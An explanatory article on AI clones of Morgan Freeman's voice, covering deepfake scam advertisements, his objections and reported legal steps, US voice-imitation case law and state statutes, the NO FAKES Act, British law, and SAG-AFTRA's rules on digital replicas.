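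*Morgan Freeman Alzheimer’s Cure Scam*, from the computer-security blog MalwareTips, describes one such campaign. In the video, an apparent interview with Freeman leads into a honey recipe that supposedly cures memory loss. The promised recipe turns out to be a sales pitch for a supplement, often on a page designed to look like a well-known news site. MalwareTips thinks the makers may have combined cloned audio with footage from unrelated interviews, and it found no verified evidence that Freeman had endorsed the product. The blog did not identify who ran the campaign, and there is no way to know whether McCreary's callers had seen this advertisement or similar ones.

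Scams that use fake celebrity endorsements are common. In a typical one, a celebrity appears to reveal a breakthrough treatment or a secret investment, and the viewer clicks through to a site that asks for personal information, payment details or a deposit (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). AARP, an American organization for older people, says in *Deepfakes and AI Scams* that its fraud helpline has seen a spike in fake endorsements. Neither source gives a figure for Freeman.

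These advertisements do more damage than the niece video did because they lead viewers to buy the products. No food or supplement has been proven to prevent, treat or cure Alzheimer's disease, so customers who trust the familiar voice waste their money, and some may also put off seeing a doctor.

### What Freeman objects to

In his short message of June 2024, Freeman said little about why he objected to the copies. He explained more in an interview with *The Guardian* published on November 10, 2025, where he talked mainly about money and complained that imitators were robbing him. TheWrap's *Morgan Freeman Says His Lawyers Are ‘Very Busy’ Cracking Down* quotes him from that interview as saying he was "a little PO'd".

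It is hard to say how much Freeman has lost. Black Enterprise's *Morgan Freeman Slams AI’s Unauthorized Use Of His Voice* said he believed the technology had cost him valuable work, but in the remarks it quoted he did not mention any job he had lost. Justine was never going to hire him for a holiday video, so at most he lost a licence fee, and he might not have granted a licence. A publisher that uses a clone of his voice to promote a book comes closer to taking a job from him.

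He returned to the subject on *CBS Mornings* on February 27, 2026, while promoting *The Dinosaurs*, a Netflix documentary series he narrates. He explained that he had to learn his way of speaking. He studied voice and diction, and learned to lower his voice and to yawn to relax his throat. Complex's *Morgan Freeman Fires Back at AI Voice Replicas* linked this training to his anger at people who copy his voice. The link seems fair, although many voices that haven't had years of training also deserve protection.

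The interviewer, Vladimir Duthiers, then asked whether he would be more willing to let AI use his voice if a company paid him. "I think that's a different outlook on it," Freeman said. He then recalled his earlier deal with an English company, which had paid him "handsomely" to use a human sound-alike. The fuller quotation in CinemaBlend's *Morgan Freeman Has A Blunt, Three-Word Response* shows that "Yeah, that works" was his recollection of what he told that company, not an answer about AI. He left open the possibility of a paid clone without agreeing to one.

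Freeman has also objected to being misrepresented. He told *The Guardian* "don't mimic me with falseness", and in November 2026 he complained to Lake that people can use the technology to make artists "say things they never said, which has happened to me". This objection fits the Biden video and the supplement advertisements much better than his complaint about pay does. He would presumably have refused to advertise a supposed cure for Alzheimer's at any price, and paying him afterwards would not have helped the people who believed the advertisement. A human sound-alike can cause the same harm, as Lawson's ad did.

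The Spanish holiday video is a less clear example. It attributed words to Freeman that he never said, including an accusation of embezzlement, but they were silly and Justine had labelled them. A viewer who noticed the label would not have been deceived. Freeman could still object that she had no business using his voice for her joke, which is roughly his third concern, privacy. If privacy means control over his own voice and face, he could complain about a clone that fooled nobody and cost him nothing. This argument covers more cases than the other two, which also makes it the easiest to dispute, since people have always done impressions of famous actors.

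He sounded more relaxed on the British programme *ITV News* in September 2026. HuffPost Greece's *Μόργκαν Φρίμαν: Η αντιγραφή της φωνής με AI είναι κλοπή* (2026) reported that he found it rather nice, in one way, that people wanted to copy him, but in another way considered it theft. He advised getting lawyers and also talked about how hard it is to trace a deepfake's source.

Freeman has also criticized Tilly Norwood, a synthetic performer whom the AI production company Particle6 introduced, according to Duke University. In the *Guardian* interview he objected that she might take parts from real actors, and on CBS he added that replacing them with artificial ones could cause tension in the business. This complaint is separate from the copying of his voice, since nobody used his voice to make her or attributed false words to him. At 88 and with steady work, he had little to fear from Norwood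 himself and was speaking for actors who still need the parts.

### Whether he is suing AI companies

Many news stories have reported that Freeman is taking AI companies to court. Nearly all of them are based on a few words in the *Guardian* interview. He said that his lawyers had been "very, very busy" and then answered a further question with "Many, yeah. Quite a few."

It is unclear what Freeman was counting. *Morgan Freeman threatens legal action over AI use of his voice* (Kornick, 2025), published by Fox News, reports that the question was about ongoing cases. TheWrap and Lake both understood him to mean instances of someone copying his voice. "Cases" can mean legal matters or instances of copying, and a lawyer might use the word for a file that never reaches court.

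Other outlets were less careful. The Daily Wire's *Morgan Freeman Is ‘A Little PO’ed’ About AI Clones* said that his lawyers were pursuing "quite a few" lawsuits against AI companies, but he is not quoted as mentioning lawsuits or AI companies. The same article said that he planned to take legal action, which fits poorly with the claim that several suits were already under way. People of Color in Tech's *Morgan Freeman Takes Legal Action Over AI Clones* (2025) said he was acting against both companies and individuals. OECD's *Morgan Freeman Takes Legal Action Against Unauthorized AI Voice Cloning* (2025), an automated entry in that organization's monitor of AI incidents, treats "the legal actions taken" as a sign that the harm is real. The entry is based on the news stories, so it adds no new evidence.

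None of these reports names a court, a defendant or a settlement, and no lawsuit by Freeman over a cloned voice is publicly known. He has probably not sued a prominent AI company, because complaints filed in American courts are normally public and reporters would be unlikely to miss one with his name on it. They could more easily miss a small suit against an obscure seller, or one filed by a company that holds his rights. A private settlement might never become public.

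People of Color in Tech also repeated a December 2024 story about a cease-and-desist letter from a little-known outlet, The Washington Mail. The story is unconfirmed, and such a letter would not be a lawsuit. Earlier in 2024, TechRadar wrote that ElevenLabs, a company that sells voice cloning, had made a voice to imitate Freeman. TechRadar gave no details and did not report any action by his lawyers.

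There is no reason to doubt that Freeman's lawyers are working on the matter. When CBS asked whether they had taken action, he answered "Yes, yes, yes" and said they were trying to "tamp that down". That phrase suggests letters to the people responsible and requests to websites. Most disputes of this sort begin that way, and many go no further. Kornick's headline about a threat of legal action is closer to what Freeman is known to have said than headlines announcing that he has taken it. Several of the claims he could bring exist in American law, but he doesn't appear to have tested them.

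### Why the copies are hard to stop

Freeman's lawyers have to know that a recording is fake before they can complain about it. McCreary needed at least two inquiries to establish this for the book clip. TechRadar found a documentary, *The Power of Chi*, that listed Freeman as its narrator both in the film and on IMDb. The voice sounded wrong to the writer, who could not tell whether Freeman had recorded it unenthusiastically or somebody had used AI. Freeman's team can check whether he took the job, but a website that receives their complaint has only their word for it, and detection software is not reliable enough to settle the dispute.

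The maker can also be hard to find. Justine's name and face were on her page, but the Biden video had only a username, and the account soon vanished. In the United States, a lawyer can sue an unnamed person and ask the court to order the platform to hand over its records on the account. This takes months and costs far more than the advertisement did, and the records may lead only to a disposable email address or to a seller in a country where an American judgment is hard to enforce.

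Asking the platform to remove the post is usually quicker, but the standard tool, a copyright notice, is poorly suited to voice clones. Websites in the United States respond to these notices because they risk liability if they ignore them. Copyright protects a particular recording, and a clone that reads a new script may not reproduce any recording that Freeman or a studio owns. If a seller has also used real interview footage, as MalwareTips suspects in the Alzheimer's campaign, the owner of the footage could send a notice about that. Otherwise Freeman's team mostly has to rely on someone at each platform to read the complaint and apply the platform's rules on impersonation and fraud.

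Removal often doesn't last, either. PolitiFact found the Biden video under several users' names after the original account had gone. Justine could delete her own post but not the copy on X, which was the one millions of people had seen. Sellers of fake cures also change the product's name, so a search for last month's supplement will miss this month's advertisement, even when the video is otherwise the same. They can also make a new clone from a few seconds of audio and give it a new script, so a platform that blocks exact copies of the old file will not catch the next one.

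The company therefore depends on strangers to report unauthorized copies. Freeman's fans alerted him to the imitation in 2024, and members of the public now call about the advertisements. These calls come only from people who suspected the voice was fake, since viewers who believed it have no reason to call.

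## Court cases and laws on imitating a voice

American law gives Freeman several grounds for suing if his lawyers can identify the person responsible for a copy of his voice. Courts began ruling on imitated voices long before AI could clone them, and the two leading cases arose from commercials that used human sound-alikes.

### Midler and Waits

In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam made nineteen television commercials for Ford Lincoln Mercury, each with a popular song from the seventies. It tried to hire the original singers and used sound-alikes for the ten songs whose singers it could not get. Bette Midler's manager turned the agency down as soon as he heard it was for a commercial. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, Midler's backup singer for ten years, and told her to imitate Midler's recording of "Do You Want to Dance" as closely as possible. Friends of Hedwig who heard the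 commercial thought that Midler was singing.

Young & Rubicam had a licence for the song and never used Midler's name or picture, so her case depended on her voice alone. The trial judge compared the agency's conduct to that of "the average thief" but found no law against imitation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reversed that decision. Noonan (1988), in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co*, agreed that copyright could not help Midler, because it protects recordings and songs but not a voice. California's publicity statute, section 3344 of the Civil Code, did not help either, because it covers the use of a person's "voice" and the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's.

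Noonan instead relied on California's common law, which judges develop case by case. He held that an advertiser commits a tort, a wrong the victim can sue over, when it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. He reasoned that the agency would hardly have asked Midler to sing if it saw no value in her voice. He added that the ruling did not cover every imitation in an advertisement, and that the First Amendment protects "informative or cultural" uses of someone's identity.

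A jury awarded Midler $400,000 in 1989. In *Midler v. Young & Rubicam Inc* (1991), the Ninth Circuit upheld that sum but denied her punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. It denied them because she had no evidence that the agency meant to hurt her and because the court had only just recognized the tort.

About three months after the first Midler decision, Frito-Lay and its agency, Tracy-Locke, broadcast a radio commercial for Doritos modelled on "Step Right Up", a Tom Waits song that makes fun of advertising. Waits had said publicly that musicians should not do commercials. *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc* (Boochever, 1992) describes how the agency hired Stephen Carter, a Dallas musician who had spent ten years perfecting an imitation of Waits's gravelly voice. The musical director warned Carter that he sounded too much like Waits to get the job. The executive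 producer asked him to tone down the imitation, but the client and the creative team disliked the result.

In a ten-minute phone call on the day of release, a Tracy-Locke executive told the agency's lawyer only that the music had a similar feeling, not that the singer sounded like Waits. The executive then offered Frito-Lay a choice between Carter's version and a safer one, recommended Carter's, and promised that the agency would cover any lawsuit. Waits heard the commercial while appearing on a Los Angeles radio programme.

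The jury gave Waits $100,000 for the market value of his services, $200,000 for his distress, $75,000 for damage to his reputation and future earning power, and $2 million in punitive damages. The appeals court upheld these awards and his legal fees. It also decided that a performer can sue over an imitated voice under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, if the imitation falsely suggests an endorsement. It struck out a separate $100,000 award on that claim only because it compensated Waits twice for the same harm. According to Adweek's *T-L/DDB Case May Impact National Ads*, the Supreme Court let the ruling stand and the agency's insurer was to pay Waits $2.5 million.

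Most of the non-punitive damages in *Waits* were for harm other than a lost fee. Waits had turned down fees for commercials for years, and this one made him look like a hypocrite. The ruling helps Freeman, who has complained about both lost pay and people putting words in his mouth, because a court following it could compensate him for a false endorsement he would never have agreed to.

The trial judge in *Waits* also set a demanding standard for the imitation. Listeners who knew Waits's voice had to believe that he was singing, and it was not enough for the commercial to remind them of him. Anyone could copy his style. Under that standard, a producer could use a slow, warm, fatherly narrator unless people who knew Freeman's voice mistook the narrator for him.

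A defendant could make the fairly weak argument that these rulings do not protect Freeman, who is known mainly for his speaking voice, because both concern singers. Noonan observed that we recognize a friend on the phone from a few words. He also discussed a 1962 case in which Bert Lahr, the Cowardly Lion in *The Wizard of Oz*, won the right to sue over a commercial with a cartoon duck that spoke in an imitation of his voice. Lahr's claim was for unfair competition, which Noonan thought did not fit Midler because she made no commercials, but it might fit a working narrator better.

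### The voice actors' case against Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors in New York, sued Lovo over clones of their voices. Lovo, a Californian company, sold AI voice-overs by subscription. The federal trial judge, Oetken (2025), had to assume that the actors' account was true when he decided which claims in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* could go ahead.

By that account, anonymous users hired both actors through Fiverr, a freelancing website. One paid Lehrman $1,200 after assuring him that the recordings were only for internal academic research. Another paid Sage $400 and told her that her recordings were test scripts for radio ads and would stay inside the company. Lovo's lawyers later identified the first buyer as an employee, and the actors say the second was a co-founder. In July 2023 the pair heard what sounded like Lehrman narrating a podcast episode he had never recorded.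 Lovo was offering his voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman".

The plaintiffs' most important success was under sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which forbid anyone to use a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo pointed out that in 2021 New York had passed a separate provision on digital replicas of dead performers, and argued that the legislature must have meant to leave the living unprotected. Oetken disagreed, because New York's highest court had already accepted in 2018 that a computer-generated image could count as someone's portrait, so lawmakers did not need to add a provision for living people. He saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "portrait", and Lovo's use of invented names did not protect it.

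The New York statute also requires a person to sue within a year of the first publication, even if they learn of it later. Oetken thought a clone might differ from a photograph because it keeps producing new recordings, each of which could restart the one-year period. He left the question open until there was more evidence, but this reading could help a celebrity who discovers an old clone still in use.

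The contract claim survived too. Lovo argued that the chat messages were not a written agreement, partly because the buyers had not used their real names. Oetken found the messages sufficient at this stage because they set out the price, the work and the limits on its use.

The actors' consumer-protection claim rested on Lovo's promise to give subscribers full commercial rights in the voices. A subscriber who used one in an advertisement could have been liable to the actor under New York law. Customers therefore bought something worth less than Lovo had claimed, and the actors could sue as competitors who lost work as a result. This theory suits a claim against a company that sells access to a clone, but Freeman would have trouble using it against someone who simply put his voice in an advertisement, because New York courts treat that as a private dispute.

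Oetken dismissed the trademark claims. A trademark identifies the source of a product, and he found that the actors' voices mainly served as the product itself. He also worried that, because trademark law does not require intent, a broad right in a voice might let established actors such as Lehrman sue newcomers who naturally sound like them.

Fame alone would not have changed that result. Oetken cited a case in which Babe Ruth's daughters could not stop the use of his photographs in a baseball calendar, because the pictures were part of the contents and did not suggest that he had endorsed the calendar. By the same logic, Freeman would have a good trademark claim over a clone that recommends a supplement and a weaker one over a clone that narrates a nature film without using his name.

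The actors did slightly better with their copyright claims. Sage could sue because Lovo had played part of her actual recording to investors. Neither actor could sue over the clones' output, because federal law expressly allows a new recording that imitates the sounds of an old one, however closely. Oetken also dismissed the claim that Lovo had infringed copyright by training its software on their recordings, but only because the actors had not explained what training involves, and he let them try again.

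He also dismissed the fraud claim, largely because it repeated the contract claim. In New York, fraud damages cover what victims actually lost, not what they might otherwise have earned.

The actors filed a new complaint on July 31, 2025 (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Berkeley-based AI company Lovo files for bankruptcy*, 2026, and the same blog's running record of the case). In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Lovo again asked Oetken to dismiss the training claim. According to its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026), Lovo filed on May 27, 2026, for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells what a company owns and pays its creditors. The filing automatically halted the lawsuit, and Oetken never held the hearing planned for June 16.

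Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224. The actors had hoped to represent everyone whose voice Lovo had used without permission, and dividing that sum among them would leave little for each person. No jury has heard the case, and other judges do not have to follow Oetken's ruling, though many will probably read it because it is detailed.

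In August 2026, Google and Meta were asking federal judges to dismiss suits by book narrators and others who say the companies used their voices to develop AI (MediaPost, *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits*, 2026).

### Why a sound-alike is harder to challenge

Lovo admitted that it had made the two voices from the actors' recordings. With a sound-alike, the parties may disagree about whether the voice was copied at all. This was the difficulty in Scarlett Johansson's dispute with OpenAI.

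Scarlett Johansson played an AI assistant in the film *Her*. In September 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked her to provide a voice for ChatGPT, and she declined. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a new version of ChatGPT with a voice called Sky, and Altman posted the single word "her". Johansson said that he had contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration, and that even her closest friends could not tell Sky's voice from hers. After her lawyers wrote to OpenAI, the company withdrew the voice but denied that it was an imitation.

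OpenAI said that Sky was another actress speaking in her natural voice, and that it had cast her before Altman approached Johansson. The Washington Post examined documents and interviewed people involved. Its reporting supported OpenAI's account and found no sign that anyone had told the actress to imitate Johansson. Researchers at Arizona State University compared Sky with about 600 actresses for the US public radio network NPR. Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky's than 98% of the other actresses' voices were, but Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's often scored as even more similar.

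If OpenAI's account is right, a claim that it had used Johansson's own voice would fail, as Midler's statutory claim did. Johansson would have needed to show deliberate imitation. OpenAI's two approaches to her and Altman's post would have helped, as Young & Rubicam's call to Midler's manager helped Midler. But Hedwig testified that the agency had told her to copy Midler, and Johansson had no such witness. The other actress also has a fair interest in earning a living with her natural voice. Johansson does not appear to have sued, so no court decided whether the resemblance was enough.

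An AI voice clone leaves better evidence of copying than a human imitation, where the only evidence may be someone's memory of what a producer asked for. During a lawsuit over a clone, the plaintiff can demand the reference recording, the training files and the instructions given to the software. If these include Freeman's interviews, the defendant can hardly call the likeness a coincidence.

A California lawsuit over an AI voice may help settle how much a plaintiff has to prove. David Greene, a former NPR host, is suing Google over a voice in NotebookLM, which can turn documents into podcast-style conversations. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reported that a judge had overruled Google's demurrer, an argument that a complaint would fail even if every fact in it were true. Greene still has to prove those facts, and Google has said that it used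 a paid actor. The case is especially relevant to Freeman because Greene is known for speaking rather than singing.

### State laws on voices and digital replicas

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which took effect in July 2024, was the first prominent state law aimed at AI copies of voices. It defines a voice as a sound that people can readily identify as a particular person's, whether it contains the real voice or a simulation. That wording covers clones and should also cover many sound-alikes, so it avoids the problem Midler had with California's statute.

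| | Tennessee | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the right | Everyone, and their heirs for at least ten years | Living people, and heirs of people with a commercially valuable identity for 70 years | Living people, and heirs of certain performers and public figures from the state for 40 years |
| What needs consent | Using a voice in advertising, knowingly publishing an unauthorized voice, or supplying a tool mainly meant to make one | Using a living person's voice on goods or in advertising, or a dead person's digital replica in a film or recording | Using a living person's voice for advertising or trade, or certain digital replicas of dead performers |
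| Parody and news | Exempt as far as the First Amendment protects them | Statute exempts news for the living, and news and parody for the dead | Courts exempt newsworthy uses for the living; statute exempts news and parody for dead performers |
| Remedies | Court order, losses and the infringer's profits, with possible criminal charges | Losses or $750, whichever is more, plus profits, with a $10,000 minimum for a dead person's replica | Court order and damages, with punitive damages for a knowing violation and possible criminal charges |

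Tennessee's law is the broadest because it can apply even without an advertisement. Someone can break it by publishing another person's voice while knowing that person has not agreed. It also covers makers of software, but only if the software's main purpose is to produce unauthorized copies. A general voice-cloning service would say that its main purpose is lawful, and most of its customers might indeed use it lawfully.

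The law's listed exceptions apply only "to the extent" that the First Amendment protects the use, so they cover only uses that the Constitution would protect anyway. A comedian would learn little from the statute about whether a sketch is legal, and would have to look to court decisions.

California's newer laws on digital replicas give living celebrities only limited protection. One, in force since 2025, covers replicas of people who have died. Another makes a contract term unenforceable if it lets a company use a replica in place of work the performer would have done in person, but only when the contract does not describe the intended uses reasonably clearly and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. New York has a similar rule. These two contract laws would not help Freeman against his imitators, who never offered him a contract.

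His main protections in California are still section 3344 and the Midler ruling. It is not certain that a clone counts as his "voice" under the statute. Noonan excluded Hedwig's imitation because she was using her own vocal cords, but no other person speaks in a clone, and its maker builds it from the celebrity's recordings. Oetken's reading of New York law also supports treating a clone as the celebrity's voice. Since January 2026, California has also let people ask a court for a quick order against such uses, and the other side normally has to obey it within two business days. For an advertisement that may run for only a few weeks, such an order could matter more than damages.

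Since June 2026, a New York law has also required advertisers to disclose synthetic performers. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. The law covers only invented performers, so it does not apply to a clone of Freeman.

A court would also have to decide which state's law applies. Waits lived in California, and Lehrman and Sage live in New York, but Freeman lives in Mississippi. New York courts generally apply the publicity law of the place where the plaintiff lives, so New York's statute might not protect him even if the advertisement ran in Manhattan. Mississippi recognizes a claim for the commercial use of someone's identity, but its courts have far less experience with such cases than California's.

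### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act would give everyone in the United States the same basic right. Members of both parties reintroduced it in the Senate and the House in April 2025. It does not appear to have become law.

The bill would require consent before anyone publishes a highly realistic digital replica of a person's voice or appearance. It would also apply to products and services whose main purpose is to make unauthorized replicas. A living adult could license a replica for up to ten years at a time, in a signed contract with a reasonably specific description of its uses. The right would pass to the person's heirs. An individual who broke the law would owe at least $5,000 for each work, or the victim's actual losses if those were higher.

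The bill's supporters include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, record companies, film studios and some technology companies, such as OpenAI and YouTube. They argue mainly that it would make the response to fakes faster and more consistent. A performer now has to work out which state's law applies while a fake spreads everywhere. Copyright notices are also poorly suited to voice clones, so the bill would create a separate notice for replicas. After receiving a notice, a website would have to remove the copy promptly and use digital fingerprints to keep identical copies from being posted again.

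The bill would also change who can be sued. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, but not from intellectual property claims. Federal appeals courts disagree on whether a state right of publicity counts as intellectual property. The Ninth Circuit has held that it does not, but the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, held in 2021 that it does, in a newsreader's case against Facebook over an advertisement with her picture. The bill would classify the new federal right as intellectual property, so websites could not use Section 230 as a defense, but they would be protected if they followed the removal rules.

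Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that those rules would lead websites to remove lawful speech. The bill exempts news, commentary, satire and parody, along with documentaries and biographical works that do not pass the replica off as genuine. But a website that receives a complaint about a cloned politician has to decide quickly whether the video is satire. It may have to pay damages if it wrongly keeps the video but loses only one post if it wrongly removes it, so most websites would remove it. Few amateur satirists could afford to go to court to get a video restored.

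Fingerprinting makes that worse, because software can match a clip but cannot detect that a news programme is showing it to debunk it. Critics also worry about a provision that would let a complainant get an anonymous user's name through a subpoena from a court clerk, without a judge first weighing the evidence. Freeman could use the provision to identify a seller of fake medicine, but a politician could also use it to identify a heckler.

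Supporters can answer that the bill penalizes people who knowingly send false notices, and that the present system also fails people, mostly victims of impersonation. The penalty is a limited safeguard because it does not apply to a celebrity who mistakenly believes that a parody is illegal. Requiring platforms to restore a disputed post unless the complainant goes to court would address more of the objection, though a fraudulent advertiser could exploit the delay.

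The bill would override state laws on digital replicas in films, recordings and other expressive works, with exceptions that include laws already in place on January 2, 2025. Tennessee's act would therefore survive in large part, as would the rights that Midler and Waits relied on. States would have less room to write stronger laws later.

A broader attempt to stop states from regulating AI failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium from a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee senator and sponsor of NO FAKES, had objected that it could undermine protections such as the ELVIS Act. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for legislation to override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and no general federal override appears to have passed, so state laws on copying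 a voice still apply.

### The gap in British law

The Save Our Voices campaign of August 2026 addresses a problem that is larger in the United Kingdom, which has no general right of publicity. British performers have rights over recordings of their performances, but these rights cover voice clones as poorly as American copyright does.

In 1959 the actor Alastair Sim asked the British courts to stop television commercials for Heinz in which another actor imitated his voice, but they refused to grant a temporary order. Nearly thirty years later, Bette Midler won her case against American advertisers on similar facts.

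A celebrity in Britain can sue for passing off, which protects a business's reputation against misrepresentation. The racing driver Eddie Irvine won such a case in 2002, after a radio station edited a photograph to make him appear to be listening to its broadcasts. A performer has to show an established reputation, a misrepresentation that would deceive the public, and damage. Freeman could win such a case over a false endorsement. It would be much harder for a little-known voice actor whose clone reads train announcements, since passengers do not know whose voice it is and do not think anyone is endorsing the train.

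That example resembles a real dispute. In 2025 the Scottish voice actor Gayanne Potter complained that ScotRail was using a synthetic announcer made from recordings she had supplied to a technology company years earlier. Someone in her position may have arguments under her contract or under data protection law, which covers recordings of an identifiable person. However, she generally cannot enforce a contract against people who are not party to it, and data protection law does not give her a straightforward right to decide who may imitate her.

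In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the British government asked whether people needed more control over digital replicas. A new right would have to leave room for impressionists and for dramas about real people. A law limited to realistic computer-made copies, as NO FAKES would be, would interfere much less with such work, but it would not have given Sim a remedy, because his imitator was human.

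### An advertisement and a parody with Freeman's voice

Suppose a company clones Freeman's voice from old interviews and uses it to recommend a memory supplement, without his consent and without mentioning AI in the advertisement. In California, this would be a very clear case of deliberately copying a distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. Tennessee's statute explicitly covers simulated voices. If New York law applied, Freeman would need to show only that the company used his recognizable voice in that state for advertising without his written consent.

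Freeman could add a federal claim for false endorsement. The Babe Ruth problem would not arise, because the voice in this advertisement is meant to make people think that he vouches for the product. Copyright would help only if the advertisement also contained part of a real recording that he owned.

Waits's award suggests that a jury might compensate Freeman for the fee a celebrity of his standing would normally charge, the damage to his reputation and his distress at appearing to sell a false cure. If the company knew it had no permission, he would also have a good argument for punitive damages. The customers have separate claims for the money they lost, and consumer-protection agencies can act against the seller over the false medical promise, regardless of whose voice is used.

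A small label reading "AI voice" would not protect the company, because New York's statute does not require deception and many people would miss the label. It might weaken any claim that depends on listeners believing Freeman took part, including the one Waits won.

Suppose a comedian uses the same clone to solemnly narrate a man's failure to assemble a bookcase, in a short online sketch whose title calls it a parody. Freeman's case is much weaker here because the sketch doesn't advertise a product. It makes fun of the grand style of his documentaries, and the First Amendment broadly protects jokes about public figures. California's courts ask whether a work adds enough creative expression to be more than a copy of the celebrity. The comedian's script and scene help meet that test, although a very accurate clone adds less creative expression than an impression does.

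A few advertisements before the video should not turn it into an advertisement, since newspapers and films also make money. The same sketch would get much less protection if a furniture shop commissioned it to sell its products. The Doritos commercial was an admitted parody of a Waits song, and the jury still awarded him more than $2 million.

Liability can also depend on what the cloned voice says. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled against the preacher Jerry Falwell, who had sued *Hustler* magazine over a crude parody that nobody could reasonably have taken as fact. A sketch in which Freeman's cloned voice confesses to a plausible crime would be riskier. If viewers believed it, Freeman might sue for defamation, though as a public figure he would have to prove that the comedian knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. A parody label would be good evidence for the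 comedian.

The label protects only the person who leaves it on. A stranger who removes it and reposts the sketch as a genuine recording would find it harder to claim parody. Freeman might still have trouble suing, because most publicity laws deal with advertising and trade, and the stranger may only want attention. Tennessee's act is the most likely of the three states' laws to apply, since it can cover someone who publishes a voice knowing its owner didn't approve.

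## What actors' contracts require before a digital copy is made

Freeman's lawyers can use these laws only after someone has copied his voice, but the producer of a union film must meet certain requirements before making a copy. These are set by a contract between SAG-AFTRA and the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios and streaming services. AI was one of the issues behind the 2023 actors' strike, and the agreement that ended the strike set out detailed rules on digital replicas.

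The rules bind only producers who sign the agreement. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* explain that the union wanted to limit AI rather than ban it, partly because labor law restricts what it can bargain over and partly because it has no control over companies outside the agreement. A film by Freeman's company with a union cast would have to follow the rules, but the people who put his voice in supplement advertisements had not signed the agreement.

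### Which copies the rules cover

SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), the memorandum of agreement with the studios, defines two main kinds of digital replica. An employment-based replica copies the voice or likeness of an actor who works on the film, and places the actor in footage or sound they did not perform. In 2023 the definition also required the actor's physical participation, which usually meant a scan. An independently created replica depicts a recognizable actor whom the producer has not hired for that role. According to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin for members, the actor might own such a replica and license it to the producer.

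Either kind of replica can consist of a voice alone, so the rules cover voice clones. They fit narrators less well than actors, because an independently created replica has to play a character, not the actor himself. If a producer cloned Freeman's voice for the part of a judge, the contract would apply. If the clone were used to talk about penguins as Morgan Freeman himself, the contract probably would not apply, and he would have to rely on the publicity laws.

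The contract defines a synthetic performer slightly more narrowly than usual, because the character must also have no human voice actor and must fill a role for which the producer has hired nobody. Under the 2023 terms, a producer who wanted to use such a character in place of a human actor had to notify the union and bargain over payment, "if any". The producer needed an individual actor's consent only if a prompt named that actor in order to copy their eyes, nose, mouth or ears, and the copied feature was recognizable in the result.

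### What counts as consent

A producer who wants to scan an actor must give at least 48 hours' notice, or give notice at the time of hiring if the scan is less than 48 hours away. The actor must consent in writing. The consent can be part of the employment contract, but it must stand out from the other terms, and the actor must sign or initial it separately. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, a guide to the 2023 terms, suggests printing the consent in bold capitals.

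Besides agreeing to the scan, an actor must consent to a "reasonably specific description of the intended use" before the producer can put the replica in new scenes. Some members asked the union whether the word "reasonably" would allow vague descriptions. The union answered that an arbitrator would still expect a specific one.

California and New York use almost the same phrase in their laws on replica contracts, and the lawyers at Loeb & Loeb's April 2026 discussion thought its meaning was still ambiguous. They found some guidance in California's legislative history, which indicates that a grant of someone's real or simulated voice in all media, everywhere and forever, would be unenforceable. That rules out the worst clauses but doesn't settle how much detail is enough. A fair test might be whether the actor can tell from the description what the replica will do and say.

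Consent normally covers one film. To use the replica in another, the producer has to ask again and negotiate separately, and cannot get this agreement when first hiring the actor. The contract makes an exception for connected projects such as a trilogy if the producer identifies each film, describes how the replica will be used in it, and employs the actor on the later films unless the actor has died by then.

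Producers can alter a performance without the actor's consent if it stays substantially as scripted or recorded. They also need no consent for ordinary post-production work, including noise reduction, changes of pitch and "an adjustment in dialogue or narration". That last exemption could matter to a narrator. Using a synthetic word to fix a mispronounced place name is probably an adjustment, but a whole new paragraph would be hard to defend as one, and the contract does not define the limit. Producers can also change dialogue without consent to sell a film in a particular market. The contract's example is replacing talk of a plane crash in the version that airlines show.

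The rules on using a replica also exempt scenes that nobody could perform without serious risk to life or health, if producers have customarily used digital technology for them. Freeman himself allows a similar exception, for showing him flying. A producer would still need his consent to scan him for such a scene.

### How actors are paid, and what happens after death

Time an actor spends being scanned counts as work. If the actor has no other paid work on the film that day, the producer generally owes a full day's pay, or half a day's pay for a four-hour session arranged around the actor's schedule.

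The producer estimates in good faith how many days the actor would have needed to perform the replica's scenes in person. For each of those days, the actor receives their usual daily rate or the union minimum, whichever is higher. If performing the scenes in person would have earned residuals, the payments due when a film moves to television, streaming or other markets, the actor receives those too.

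The producer owes nothing extra if the actor's salary would have covered the additional days, or if the replica only changes a scene that the actor performed. Extra pay is also not automatic under Schedule F, the terms for actors who receive a large flat fee for a film. Freeman very likely works on such terms, so he would have to negotiate any additional payment. The formula mainly helps actors who are paid by the day or week.

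Extras have weaker pay terms, because a day's pay for making the replica also covers its use in the same film. The 2023 agreement bars producers from using replicas to avoid hiring the number of extras that the union's terms cover. For feature films, it raised that number from 57 a day to 85. A director who needs a crowd of 500 can therefore still create most of it digitally.

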